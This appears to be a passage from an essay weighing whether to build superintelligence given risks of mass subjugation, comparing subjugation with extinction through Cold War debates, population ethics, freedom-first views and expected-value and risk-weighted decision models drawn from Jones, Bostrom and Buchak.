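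Stating a probability in words can also hide disagreement that would be obvious in numbers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The reply shows less than its defenders sometimes claim. The council's refusal shows that it acted as if the chance were below some threshold, but not what figure it believed. It may have refused only because it had no money or because it follows a different decision rule. More importantly, an implied probability can be as unfounded as a stated one. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that every policy implies something about the odds and still ask the government for reasons the public can examine.

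How much the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. If independent audits of military AI would be worth their cost even at a 0.3% risk, a government could order them without settling whether Clare or nonplus is closer to the truth. But the uncertainty does matter for a decision to go ahead with superintelligence only if the risk of subjugation is below 5%, because the three sets of inputs above give 1%, 6% and 15%.

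## How bad subjugation would be, compared with extinction and with the gains of freedom

Whether the risk is worth running also depends on how bad subjugation would be. Three comparisons are easy to confuse:

- a subjugated person's life against no life at all;
- a subjugated world against an empty one;
- what people would lose through subjugation against what they would gain from a free future.

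Three questions can have different answers: whether a subjugated person's life is worth living, whether a world of mass subjugation is better than extinction, and whether the gains of freedom justify risking subjugation. A slave may be glad to be alive even though most people in her world are so miserable that an empty world would be better. Subjugation could also be much better than extinction but still too bad to risk for a modest gain.

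### "Better red than dead"

During the Cold War, the comparison between a subjugated world and an empty one mattered for nuclear policy. Resisting the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons might lead to a war that killed everyone, while disarming might let Soviet rule spread across the world. Some people said "better red than dead", and others reversed the slogan.

Andrén (2019) recounts in *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility* that Jaspers, a German philosopher, gave a radio talk about the bomb in 1956 and published a long book on it in 1958. The book appeared in English in 1961 as *The Future of Mankind*. Jaspers thought the bomb could end life, and that humanity would probably destroy itself unless people changed how they lived and governed themselves. But he considered total rule a danger of the same order, because it could destroy what makes life worth living by abolishing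 freedom and human dignity. He counted both Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union as totalitarian. Toyoizumi, in *Human Dignity in Jaspers’ Criticism of Totalitarianism*, links this view to the work of Jaspers's friend Hannah Arendt.

Jaspers had lived under such a regime. The Nazis planned to send him and his wife to a concentration camp in 1945, but the American army took Heidelberg first, according to TIME's *Fate Is Not Blind* (1961). Printculture's *Spoken in 1945* reproduces a passage from his book on German guilt in which he imagined a dictatorship taking over the English-speaking countries from within, after which no free country would be left to liberate anyone. He did not believe people could be enslaved forever, but he thought this would be a very distant comfort.

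Jaspers's claim is weaker than "better dead than red". A regime could destroy what makes life worth living for many people without destroying it for everyone, and it might later fall. He also held that no situation is absolutely hopeless, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for extinction.

The philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook argued about the choice more directly. In April 1958 the *New Leader* published Hook's article "A Foreign Policy for Survival" (BRACERS, 2004). In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell recalled Hook as thinking that Soviet rule over the world would be worse than the end of the human race. Russell had replied that nobody knows the future, and that it might be far better than the past if people survived. He argued that Genghis Khan was horrible but Kublai Khan, who ruled soon afterwards, was admirable. He admitted that Hook could have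 found plenty of counterexamples, and that his own preference for hope "was not a logical argument".

Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, gave a better version. The American revolutionary Patrick Henry had demanded liberty or death, but his death might have helped other people become free, whereas a nuclear war that killed everyone would leave nobody to free. Russell added that the many dreadful tyrannies of the past had all ended or been reformed, so even the worst communist regime might improve over later generations. He believed that most people since the invention of farming had lived with hardship and too much work, but he wanted humanity to survive because of what people might still achieve.

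Hook's own writing is more guarded than Russell's summary of it. In *The Cold War and the West* (1962), Hook rejected the idea that survival at any moral cost is better than non-existence. But he did not think the West had to choose between surrender and a war that killed everyone. He called that choice ["patently absurd"](Hook) because deterrence was already preventing both.

He also warned that disarmament might bring both evils, leaving the West "both Red and Dead". Another contributor to the same symposium rejected both slogans because there were still many ways to avoid the choice.

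Hook argued that people who died fighting Hitler could ask why they had been expected to die resisting evils that others now found tolerable. This argument has force if some people survive to live in freedom, as Hook expected even after a nuclear war, but it fails if nobody does, because the soldiers died for people who would outlive them. He also argued that right and wrong still apply when no one will survive, just as passengers on a sinking ship may not trample one another to reach the lifeboats. That is true, but it shows only that some acts are wrong even at the end of the world, not that an empty world is better than a subjugated one.

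Hook also doubted that tyranny would end, because resistance to Hitler had depended on countries that were still free. A world regime with the only nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any town that hid rebels, and the neighbours would press the rebels to give themselves up. This is a serious objection to Russell, whose examples all come from a world with more than one state. The Soviet Union did later liberalise and collapse, as Russell thought such a regime might, but it too had free rivals.

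Their disagreement can be put in numbers. Suppose that humanity will last another 10,000 years unless a war kills everyone, that a world tyranny has the same chance of ending every year, and that people stay free once it ends. An empty year counts as 0 and a free year as +1. If D is the tyranny's average length in years when nothing cuts it short, people can expect to spend D × (1 − e^(−10,000/D)) of the 10,000 years under it. Survival and extinction are then equally good at these values of D:

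| Value of a year of tyranny | Average length at which survival and extinction are equally good |
|---|---|
| −1 | About 6,300 years |
| −2 | About 3,500 years |
| −10 | About 900 years |

Hook's case holds only if the tyranny lasts for many centuries and makes life worse than nothing. Russell is right that survival is better than extinction under any shorter tyranny, even a very cruel one. If a year of life under tyranny has any positive value, survival is better however long the tyranny lasts.

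Other writers thought the choice could not depend on what the regime was like. The American journalist Irving Kristol asked whether "no world" could ever be preferable to some worlds, and in May 1958 Worldview's *The Quick and the Dead* answered that it never could. The editorial argued that a person may choose to die so that others can live, but that nobody may take part in the suicide of the species. That is mainly an argument about what people may do to one another, and an empty world could be better than a subjugated one even if nobody had the right to bring it about. Russell made a similar point in 1959, in a passage that The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter* quotes. He conceded that the preference for no world over a communist one is hard to refute by abstract argument, but doubted that those who held it had the right to kill everyone who disagreed.

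Researchers on existential risk took up the comparison again decades later, in a 2017 report by the Global Priorities Project, written with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Finland's foreign ministry. It warned that a long future under an especially brutal world regime "could arguably be worse than complete extinction". Annabaa (2020) quotes this in an article on how AI might help such a regime last. This warning covers only regimes that are both long-lived and brutal, and the report gives no reason to think that comfortable subjugation would be worse than extinction.

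### A subjugated life and no life

People who have lived under subjugation are best placed to judge how bad it is. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, wrote of his boyhood in his 1845 *Narrative*: "I often found myself regretting my own existence, and wishing myself dead". He believed he would have killed himself but for the hope of being free. Harriet Jacobs, who escaped from slavery in North Carolina, wrote in 1861 that she had prayed for her baby son to die, then prayed much harder for him to live when he fell ill, but a few lines later she wrote that "Death is better than slavery."

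Jacobs's two prayers show that such testimony is hard to interpret. She could think her son's life worse than death and still be unable to want him dead. Most enslaved people did not kill themselves, but that does not show they thought their lives were good. They had children and parents to care for, many believed suicide was a sin, and some hoped to escape. People can also have reason to continue a life they would not have chosen to start.

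Douglass's remark about hope is especially relevant to a permanent regime. In the same article, Tucker Davey of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on existential risk, describes a regime worse than extinction as one that would leave people with no freedom, privacy or control over their lives, and no hope of escape. Enslaved Americans could hope to reach Canada or to see abolition. If people under a world regime had no such hope, they might find equally harsh treatment harder to bear. But people without hope of political change can still find meaning in friends, work or religion.

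Some testimony is more favourable. Between 1936 and 1938 the Federal Writers' Project, a government programme, interviewed more than 2,000 people who had been enslaved in the United States. Some spoke warmly of their former owners or said they had eaten better under slavery. But most had been children when slavery ended, and many were poor and hungry during the Depression. Most of the interviewers were also white, and Black people in the segregated South had good reason not to tell white strangers what they thought of white people.

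All this evidence comes from people who survived long enough to speak or write, so it leaves out those who died on slave ships or were worked to death. It also concerns one kind of subjugation, in which owners could beat people and sell their children. It is strong evidence that such treatment can make people wish they had never lived, but weak evidence about gentler forms of unchecked power. No one can report what non-existence is like, so anyone who compares it with their own life is judging value as well as describing experience.

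### Adding up the lives in a world

Even if researchers knew how good each life in a subjugated world was, they would need a way to combine those values to judge the world as a whole. The **total view** in population ethics adds up everyone's wellbeing, counting a life not worth living as negative, so an empty world has a total of zero. A world of 10 billion subjugated people would be better than an empty one if each life were worth +5, and worse if each were worth −5.

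The case for letting happiness offset misery is that people already accept it. Parents know that a few children in every generation will have terrible lives, but hardly anyone thinks that everyone should stop having children. The total view also counts whatever good subjugated people find. A weaver living under a tyranny may love her husband and enjoy singing, and those things still have value for her despite her rulers' power.

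The total view also counts the rulers' own happiness, which is harder to accept. Suppose that 10 billion subjects have lives worth −10 each and 1 billion members of the ruling class have lives worth +100 each. The total is zero. If the rulers then made one happy digital copy of themselves, the world would count as better than an empty one, even though no subject's life had improved. Defenders can answer that on the total view the regime is still wrong, because the same resources would do far more good in a free society. That is a good argument against setting up such a regime, but the regime would still rank above extinction.

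**Suffering-focused views** give relieving misery priority over creating happiness. Some give suffering extra weight, and others hold that no amount of happiness can offset the worst suffering. The best argument for them is that happiness for some people doesn't compensate others who suffer. A million strangers enjoying themselves elsewhere does nothing for a prisoner being tortured. Parents who accept a risk for their child at least hope that the same child will enjoy a good life, but a subjugated person whose whole life is torment gets nothing in return.

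Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk study "s-risks", which they define as risks of suffering vastly greater than all that has existed on Earth so far. A regime that kept trillions of digital minds in torment would qualify. On the view that nothing can offset such suffering, an empty world would be better than a world with that regime, no matter how happy everyone else was.

The same view also counts against free futures. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that someone who cared only about reducing suffering should want a ruler to kill everyone painlessly. Even a free future would include some terrible accidents and illnesses. If one person in a million suffered more than any happiness could offset, a free civilisation of 100 billion would contain 100,000 such people, and the strictest version of the view would rank extinction above it.

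A suffering-focused view might also rank a comfortable tyranny above freedom. The World Controllers of *Brave New World* have nearly abolished misery, while free people sometimes fall into despair and refuse help. Such a view therefore gives a strong reason to fear brutal subjugation, but not necessarily subjugation itself.

Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested how ordinary people make these judgements in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In some, they asked what balance of happy and unhappy people would make a population good overall. On average, participants required more happy people than unhappy ones. Someone who requires at least 60% of people to be happy and the rest unhappy, with equally strong feelings on both sides, gives each unhappy life 60/40, or 1.5 times, the weight of a happy one. If she required 75%, the weight would be three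 times, but enough happy lives could still outweigh the unhappy ones.

By either standard, a world with nine miserable subjects for every happy ruler would be worse than an empty one. But the experiments do not show whether subjugated people would be miserable. They also give some reason to distrust first impressions. Some participants thought that adding suffering people would improve a world whose inhabitants suffered even more, because it raised average happiness. Participants gave more weight to total happiness when the researchers prompted them to reflect. A survey can show which views people hold and how stable those views are, but a majority can be wrong about ethics, as majorities have been about slavery.

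### Putting freedom first

Many people object to subjugation for reasons that have little to do with happiness. The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a reasonably prosperous society should restrict basic liberties only to protect liberty itself, never to make people richer. People need these liberties to decide what to live for and to change their minds about it. There is also a practical argument for keeping the power to remove rulers, since people can use it to demand better hospitals later. If they trade it for better hospitals now, they must rely on the rulers to keep their promise.

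Dean Ball takes a similar view of a future in which rulers no longer need the public's cooperation. He writes that no amount of discovery, technical progress or economic growth would be worth the loss of long-run individual autonomy. If that is true of any loss of autonomy, however small, then even a slight loss would outweigh any amount of these gains, which is hard to accept.

Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. Suppose a world health agency could prevent nearly all of those deaths, but only if every adult had to take one blood test a year and no court, parliament or voter could ever withdraw the agency's power to require it. The agency would dominate everyone in one small part of their lives, but over a century the tests would prevent roughly a billion deaths. A strict priority for autonomy would require people to refuse this arrangement, and I doubt that many would.

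The example concerns only the blood test. Someone might refuse because they fear a larger loss later, since the agency could use its power to gain more, but that fear would disappear if the agency could not extend its power.

Ball does not have to accept the strict rule. He allows collective action against a small class of serious risks if it is as narrow as possible, and he says that autonomy should take priority even if this "sometimes" means less security or growth. When he says that no growth could justify the loss of autonomy, he is talking about a world in which people have lost most of their say. A more plausible principle is that people can give up small amounts of autonomy for large benefits, but should not give up the power to contest whoever rules them. It would allow the blood test but forbid handing a government to an AI system that nobody can remove.

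The strict rule has a further difficulty when outcomes are uncertain. If no benefit could justify mass subjugation, it seems none could justify even a one-in-a-billion chance of it. Every available option carries some chance of subjugation, including declining the technology. People who followed the rule would therefore have to choose whichever option made subjugation least likely and ignore everything else, even if that option were extinction, which would reduce the chance to zero.

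Whether a freedom-first view favours extinction over subjugation depends on how it treats unfreedom. If being dominated is bad in itself, a world full of slaves may be worse than an empty one. If unfreedom is only the absence of something good, an empty world has no more freedom than a subjugated one, and the subjugated one has whatever other goods its people enjoy. Ranking freedom above welfare implies that a free future is better than a comfortable tyranny, but it leaves open whether the tyranny is better than extinction.

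| View | Comfortable subjugation against extinction | Brutal subjugation against extinction | Free future against comfortable subjugation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Subjugation is better | Extinction is better if misery exceeds happiness | Whichever has more total wellbeing |
| Strict suffering-focused view | Extinction is better if any extreme misery remains | Extinction is better | Whichever has less extreme misery |
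| Freedom first, unfreedom bad in itself | Extinction may be better | Extinction is better | The free future |
| Freedom first, unfreedom only a lack | Subjugation is better | Depends on how miserable people are | The free future |

On all four views, sufficiently brutal subjugation can be worse than extinction. The views disagree about comfortable subjugation, so anyone claiming that "subjugation is worse than death" needs to specify which kind they mean.

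### The loss against the gain

Even if we knew whether subjugation is worse than extinction, we would still need to compare it with the gains of a free future. Those gains depend partly on how good life already is. In this invented example, an empty world is worth 0, a free future 90, comfortable subjugation 10 and brutal subjugation −60. The table shows the gain from a free future (G) and the loss from subjugation (L), both relative to the present continuing, for someone who thinks the present is fairly good and for someone who thinks it is fairly bad.

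| Value of the present continued | G | L if comfortable | L if brutal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 50 | 120 |
| 20 | 70 | 10 | 80 |

Comfortable subjugation is better than extinction in both rows. But the person who likes the present would lose more from subjugation than she would gain from a free future, while the person who dislikes the present would gain seven times as much as he would lose. The ratio of L to G helps set the break-even probability.

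One way to measure part of the loss is to ask what people would accept in exchange for it. Alícia Adserà, Andreu Arenas and Carles Boix (2023) asked people in Brazil, France and the United States to choose between pairs of imaginary societies that differed in several ways, including the respondent's income and whether the country held free elections. Judging by their choices, people would on average have needed at least three times their income to accept a country without free elections.

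The average survey respondent would give up elections if her income tripled, so she values them highly but would trade them for enough money. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. On that assumption, a tenfold rise in income is worth about 2.1 times as much as a threefold one, so she should gladly give up elections for it. If advanced AI made everyone that rich, the survey would seem to support accepting an undemocratic future.

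The survey shows that many people weigh political freedom against money, but not how they should weigh it or how bad they would consider permanent subjugation. The respondents were imagining a country without free elections, which might still have courts, private life and neighbouring countries to flee to. Nobody asked them about accepting rulers whom their grandchildren could never remove. An average also hides people who would refuse at any price, and the respondents' answers had no real consequences for them.

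A small loss of freedom can outweigh a small risk of extinction if the loss is permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from Forethought, describes a hypothetical strong world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from engineered disease this century, but would permanently make the future 5% less valuable through authoritarian control and lost diversity. If a surviving civilisation without that government is worth 100, rejecting the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95. Rejecting it is therefore better, even though extinction is far worse than a 5% loss. Accepting it would be better if the permanent loss were below 1%.

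The essay also warns against giving every lasting dictatorship the same value. A dictator who could never be removed might try to do as much harm as possible, as much good as possible, or anything in between. On a view that puts freedom first, even the kindest dictator could not make up for the loss of freedom.

If value grows in proportion to the number of happy people, a free civilisation spread across the galaxy could be worth so much that almost any risk of subjugation on Earth would be acceptable. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online discussion, MacAskill explained why he finds that hard to accept. He compared a large, happy and peaceful society that never left the solar system with a gamble that had a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a society twenty times as large. If value is proportional to numbers,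 the gamble is worth twice as much (10% × 20 = 2), but choosing it still seemed wrong to him.

One explanation is that value has an upper limit. If that limit is 100 and the smaller society already achieves 90, the larger one can be worth at most 100, and the gamble at most 10. Another participant, Tyler John, thought it odd that there should be a limit on how many good lives are worth having. David Manheim suggested there might be one because nearly identical lives add little to one another. MacAskill granted that views on which additional good lives add less and less value have serious problems too, and said he had no view he was happy with.

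If there is a limit to how good happiness can make a future, there may also be a limit to how bad misery can make one. A tyranny that torments 100 billion people could then be hardly worse than one that torments 10 billion, a conclusion that seems callous towards the other 90 billion. If there is no limit to how bad misery can make a future, a large enough tyranny would be worse than any free future could be good, and even a small chance of such a tyranny could outweigh the entire possible gain.

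## Weighing by expected value

Given numerical values for a free future, subjugation and the baseline, one can calculate the risk of subjugation above which going ahead has a lower expected value than declining.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that going ahead can end in only two ways, in a free future worth G or in subjugation worth B, and that declining leads to a baseline worth S. If the chance of subjugation is p, going ahead has an expected value of (1 − p)G + pB. This is greater than S when

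p < (G − S)/(G − B).

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. The table uses invented values of 100 for the free future and 10 for a safe baseline. In the last two columns, the baseline also has a 20% chance of ending in subjugation.

| Value of subjugation (B) | Break-even, safe baseline | Value of the dangerous baseline | Break-even, dangerous baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 45% | −12 | 56% |
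| −1,000 | 8% | −192 | 27% |
| −10,000 | 0.9% | −1,992 | 21% |

If the baseline is safe, someone who thinks subjugation is ten times worse than another person does should accept less than a fifth as much risk. The right value for B depends on the views about subjugated lives compared earlier. Only the relative sizes of the values matter, so multiplying them all by a thousand would not change the break-even risk. But if subjugation is worth −1,000, raising the value of the free future from 100 to 1,000 raises the break-even risk from 8% to about 50%.

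The gamble is more attractive if declining it also risks subjugation. Bostrom warns, for instance, that enforcing a pause in AI development might require a control apparatus that pushed the world towards totalitarianism. If declining carries a 20% risk of subjugation and B is −100, S falls to (20% × −100) + (80% × 10) = −12, and the break-even risk rises to 112/200, or 56%. However terrible subjugation is, the break-even cannot fall below 20%, because going ahead at a lower risk would make subjugation less likely and also offer a chance of freedom. Even someone who thinks subjugation is almost infinitely bad might therefore have reason to go ahead.

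The formula overstates the tolerable risk because it leaves out the chance that going ahead avoids subjugation but still doesn't produce freedom. Suppose going ahead has only a 30% chance of producing a free future, and the outcomes other than freedom and subjugation are no better than a safe baseline. Going ahead is then better when 30% × (G − S) is greater than p × (S − B). The tolerable risk falls from 45% to about 25% when B is −100, and from 8% to under 3% when B is −1,000.

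The rough totals of 1%, 6% and 15% for mass subjugation allowed for the chance that superintelligence never arrives. People deciding whether to build it should leave out that chance, which raises the figures to about 2%, 8% and 17%. If B is −100 and the baseline is safe, all three are low enough to justify going ahead, even with only a 30% chance of a free future. If B is −1,000, only the 2% is clearly low enough. So people who agree on the probabilities could still reach opposite conclusions if they assign different values to B.

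### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. The calculations here are from his 2023 working paper. In his simpler model, using advanced AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a small chance of killing everyone. He gives death a value of zero.

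Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption (1% × 6), which is less than the 10% gain from growth. Doubling the risk to 2% raises the loss to 12% and reverses the answer, so people should not use the AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures.

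If using the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, people should use it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, and then stop. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, they should continue for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one in three chance of extinction over that period.

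Economists measure this loss of value with a number, γ, which is 1 in the case just described. When γ is above 1, no amount of consumption can raise wellbeing past a certain level. When γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

Jones's other model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

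| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If wellbeing has a ceiling, unlimited consumption is hardly better than rapid growth, because people in rich countries are already fairly near the ceiling. Longer lives make a much larger difference because they add years of life, which are also what extinction takes away, and the ceiling on the benefits of consumption does not reduce the value of those years.

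Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. With a γ of 2 and unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if lives stay the same length, because extinction would count as a greater loss. But it rises from 30% to 91% if the death rate halves, because every later generation would live longer too. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

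Jones does not claim to have found the right level of risk. He notes that his models treat a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree. If they are right, his cut-offs are too high. His results also depend heavily on γ, and nobody has observed how people value a 55-fold rise in consumption from today's American level.

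### Bostrom on when to launch

The 97% cut-off in Bostrom's simplest model depends on the average remaining life rising from 40 years to 1,400. If it rose only to 60 years, Bostrom finds that the cut-off would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom then asks when to launch a superintelligence. Waiting gives safety research time to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but some people die before they can benefit. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and a little over nine years for 50%. If research achieves nothing, people should launch at once even at a 95% risk, but never at 99%. With a discount rate of 3% a year, which gives less weight to later years, they should never launch at a 50% risk unless research can reduce it.

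In a more detailed version, researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to test. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly until the system exists and then, in many cases, pausing for months or a few years before releasing it. Houlden (2024), in a post also called *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's model to allow for pauses. Houlden later reported that an error in the code had hidden some cases where pausing was best.

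Bostrom's basic timing model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. He converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. But 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.8% of the world's population each year, since most people now alive will die several decades from now. Using 0.8% in his formula lengthens the eight-month delay to about eleven years, or somewhat less after accounting for the rise in the death rate as today's population ages.

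Bostrom says anyone looking for the best date all things considered would have to include other factors. One critic replied that counting only people now alive practically decides the answer, because existing people care whether humanity continues after them. Bostrom answered that philosophers often work out what follows from a single view, and that governments give much more weight to living citizens than to distant generations. The critic agreed that governments give future people less weight, but pointed out that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

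The critic's point can greatly change the result. If a woman values humanity's survival as much as 10,000 extra years of her own life, launching is worthwhile for her only when (1 − x) × 11,400 > 10,040, where x is the risk of extinction. That risk must then be below about 12%, instead of 97%.

### If the bad outcome is worse than death

If the bad outcome is subjugation instead of death, its value changes from zero to an amount that depends on how long people live under it and how bad each year is. The medicine that gives free people 1,400 years of life might let subjugated people live just as long.

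| What happens if the launch goes wrong | Value in years of ordinary life | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies at once | 0 | 97% |
| 40 years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good | −40 | 94% |
| 1,400 years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good | −1,400 | 49% |
| 1,400 years, each ten times as bad | −14,000 | 9% |

The value assigned to subjugation also changes the best time to launch. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's best delay is eight months. Giving subjugation a value of −1,400 extends that delay to about seven years, even with his own death rate.

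Jones's cut-offs were lower to begin with. With a γ of 2 and 10% growth, his 4.9% cut-off falls to about 2.5% if subjugation is as bad as the baseline is good, and to about 0.5% if it is ten times as bad. If AI also halves the death rate, his 29% cut-off falls to about 17% and 4% in the same two cases.

Comfortable subjugation has the opposite effect. If each year of it were half as good as an ordinary year, 1,400 years would be worth 700 ordinary years, compared with 40 for declining. Bostrom's method would then favour going ahead even if subjugation were certain. People who put freedom first would reject that conclusion even if they accepted all the probabilities, because the calculation counts years and comfort but gives freedom no value of its own.

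### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Maximising expected value can lead to strange choices when the stakes have no limit. In the St Petersburg game, you toss a coin until it lands heads. You win £2 if that takes one toss, £4 if it takes two, £8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible ending adds £1 to the expected value (1/2 × £2, 1/4 × £4, 1/8 × £8), so the total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay even £100 to play.

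Philosophers use the word **fanaticism** for giving up something valuable and certain for a tiny chance of something enormously better. Weighing the gamble on a free future by expected value can lead to fanaticism. If a free civilisation could spread across the galaxy, it might be worth a trillion on a scale where the baseline is worth 10 and subjugation −1,000. Going ahead would then have the higher expected value as long as the chance of a free future was above about one in a billion.

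The same reasoning can be used against going ahead. Suppose a tyrant might spread misery across the galaxy, an outcome worth minus a trillion, while the free future is worth only 100. People should then decline unless the risk is below about one in 11 billion. If galactic happiness is also possible and worth plus a trillion, the break-even risk is 50%. If galactic misery is ten times as bad as galactic happiness is good, it is about 9%. The decision then depends on the ratio between two quantities that nobody can measure, and the lives of the 8 billion people now alive hardly affect it.

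Still, fanaticism is hard to avoid without giving up something else that seems reasonable. Most people would give up 1% of their chance of winning a prize to make the prize ten times as good. But after 2,000 such trades, someone who began certain to win would have about a one in 540 million chance. Anyone who rejects that result has to refuse one of the trades, although each looked as good as the one before.

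One response is to ignore any probability below a threshold, such as one in a million. But a developer could then divide a project with a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe into a hundred steps, each with a risk of about 1 in 10 million, and ignore all of the risk.

### Putting a limit on value

A limit on how good a future can be would prevent some of these results. If no future can be worth more than 100, a one in a billion chance of the best one adds at most 0.0000001 to the expected value, so nobody should give up a decent baseline for it. *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates the appeal of a limit with a more extreme version of MacAskill's gamble, in which people would give up a happy society of 100 billion for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

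The main drawback is that what people should do may depend on lives they can't affect. Suppose that x billion happy lives have a total value of 100x/(x + 1), which never reaches 100. People can either create 1 billion happy lives for certain or take a 40% chance of creating 3 billion. If nobody else ever exists, the certain option is worth 50 and the gamble has an expected value of 30. But if a trillion happy people already live on distant planets, the gamble adds about 20% more expected value than the certain option, because each extra life then adds almost the same value as the one before. It seems absurd that the choice should depend on distant people whom nobody here will ever meet.

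If the universe is already full of happy lives, the limit also gives much less protection against fanaticism. Humanity could change the total only slightly, so value would rise almost in proportion to the number of lives it added.

If happiness has a limit but misery does not, as the earlier comparison of larger and smaller tyrannies suggested, very unlikely disasters can outweigh everything else in the decision. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that people could reach about 10²² star systems. If a good society around one star is close to the limit, even a one in 10²² chance that someone would fill them all with torment could make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Extinction would then look better than either taking the risk or declining it.

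Limits on both happiness and misery would avoid this result. Suppose the limits were 100 and −1,000, and the safe baseline were worth 10. A free future at the upper limit would then justify at least an 8% risk of subjugation. If the lower limit were −10,000, that figure would be 0.9%. Someone would still have to choose the limits, because the case for having them does not determine where they should be.

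### Which futures survival makes likelier

Superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, but the value of that protection depends partly on how much more likely it makes an extremely good future. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a forum post, argues that preventing an early extinction may not make such a future much more likely. It uses its author's estimate that the future contains 1.4 × 10⁵² human lives in expectation, nearly all of them in a few extremely good scenarios. Preventing an early extinction makes the worst scenarios less likely, but the last person might simply die in 2050 instead of 2049. Similarly, a pen missing from a desk is far more likely to be somewhere else in the house than on Mars.

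The comparison is weak as a general rule, because two futures can be close in value without one being likely to replace the other. If engineers deflect an asteroid, the world keeps whatever chance of a splendid future it already had. The objection is stronger when the danger comes from a lasting problem. If two hostile states narrowly avoid a war that would have killed everyone, they may still fight such a war ten years later.

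In either case, the value of preventing extinction depends on all the futures that might follow. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, a free future 100, a middling one 10 and subjugation −100. If a surviving world has a 10% chance of freedom and a 5% chance of subjugation, and is otherwise middling, survival is worth 13.5 on average, far less than a free future. If the chance of subjugation is 30% instead, survival is worth −14 on average.

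Like the strong world government considered earlier, a technology could make people safer and still make the future worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* separates the effect on the chance of avoiding catastrophe from the effect on how good the future is if people avoid it. The same method works when extinction is the only catastrophe considered. Suppose a new system raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90% but, by concentrating power, lowers the average value of a surviving world from 50 to 40. The extra safety adds 5 (10% × 50), but the lower value of surviving worlds subtracts 9 (90% × 10), so the expected value falls from 40 to 36.

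## Risk aversion

A risk-averse person gives bad outcomes more weight than expected value does. This can change whether a gamble between freedom and subjugation is worth taking, and one philosopher has used risk aversion to argue that humanity would do better to die out.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, introduces risk aversion with the example of a birdwatcher called Sheila. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, depending on whether the birds have migrated. The gamble has the higher expected value, 50 species against 49, yet choosing the certain 49 seems sensible.

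Pettigrew stipulates that Sheila enjoys her two hundredth bird species as much as her first, so diminishing enjoyment doesn't explain her choice. The people in Jones's models, by contrast, avoid gambles because extra consumption is worth less to them as they get richer.

Lara Buchak's theory of **risk-weighted expected utility** allows for people like Sheila. It starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function R of the chance of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the value of an option is

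u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

R rises steadily from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1. If R(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If R(x) = xⁿ and n is above 1, R(x) is smaller than x, so possible improvements count for less and the worst outcome counts for more. Sheila's gamble is then worth 100 × (1/2)ⁿ.

| n | Weight on seeing none | Weight on seeing 100 | Value of the gamble, in species |
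|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| 1.1 | 53% | 47% | 47 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 35% | 35 |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 25 |
| About 2.6 | 83% | 17% | 17 |

Sheila should take the certain 49 once n is above about 1.03. The last row is close to the most caution Buchak considers reasonable. As Mogensen reports in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2024), Buchak thinks people can reasonably care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half.

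This kind of caution gives an unlikely disaster more weight than its probability and an unlikely triumph far less. When n is 2, a 1% chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of about 2%, while a 1% chance of the best outcome gets a weight of only 0.01%.

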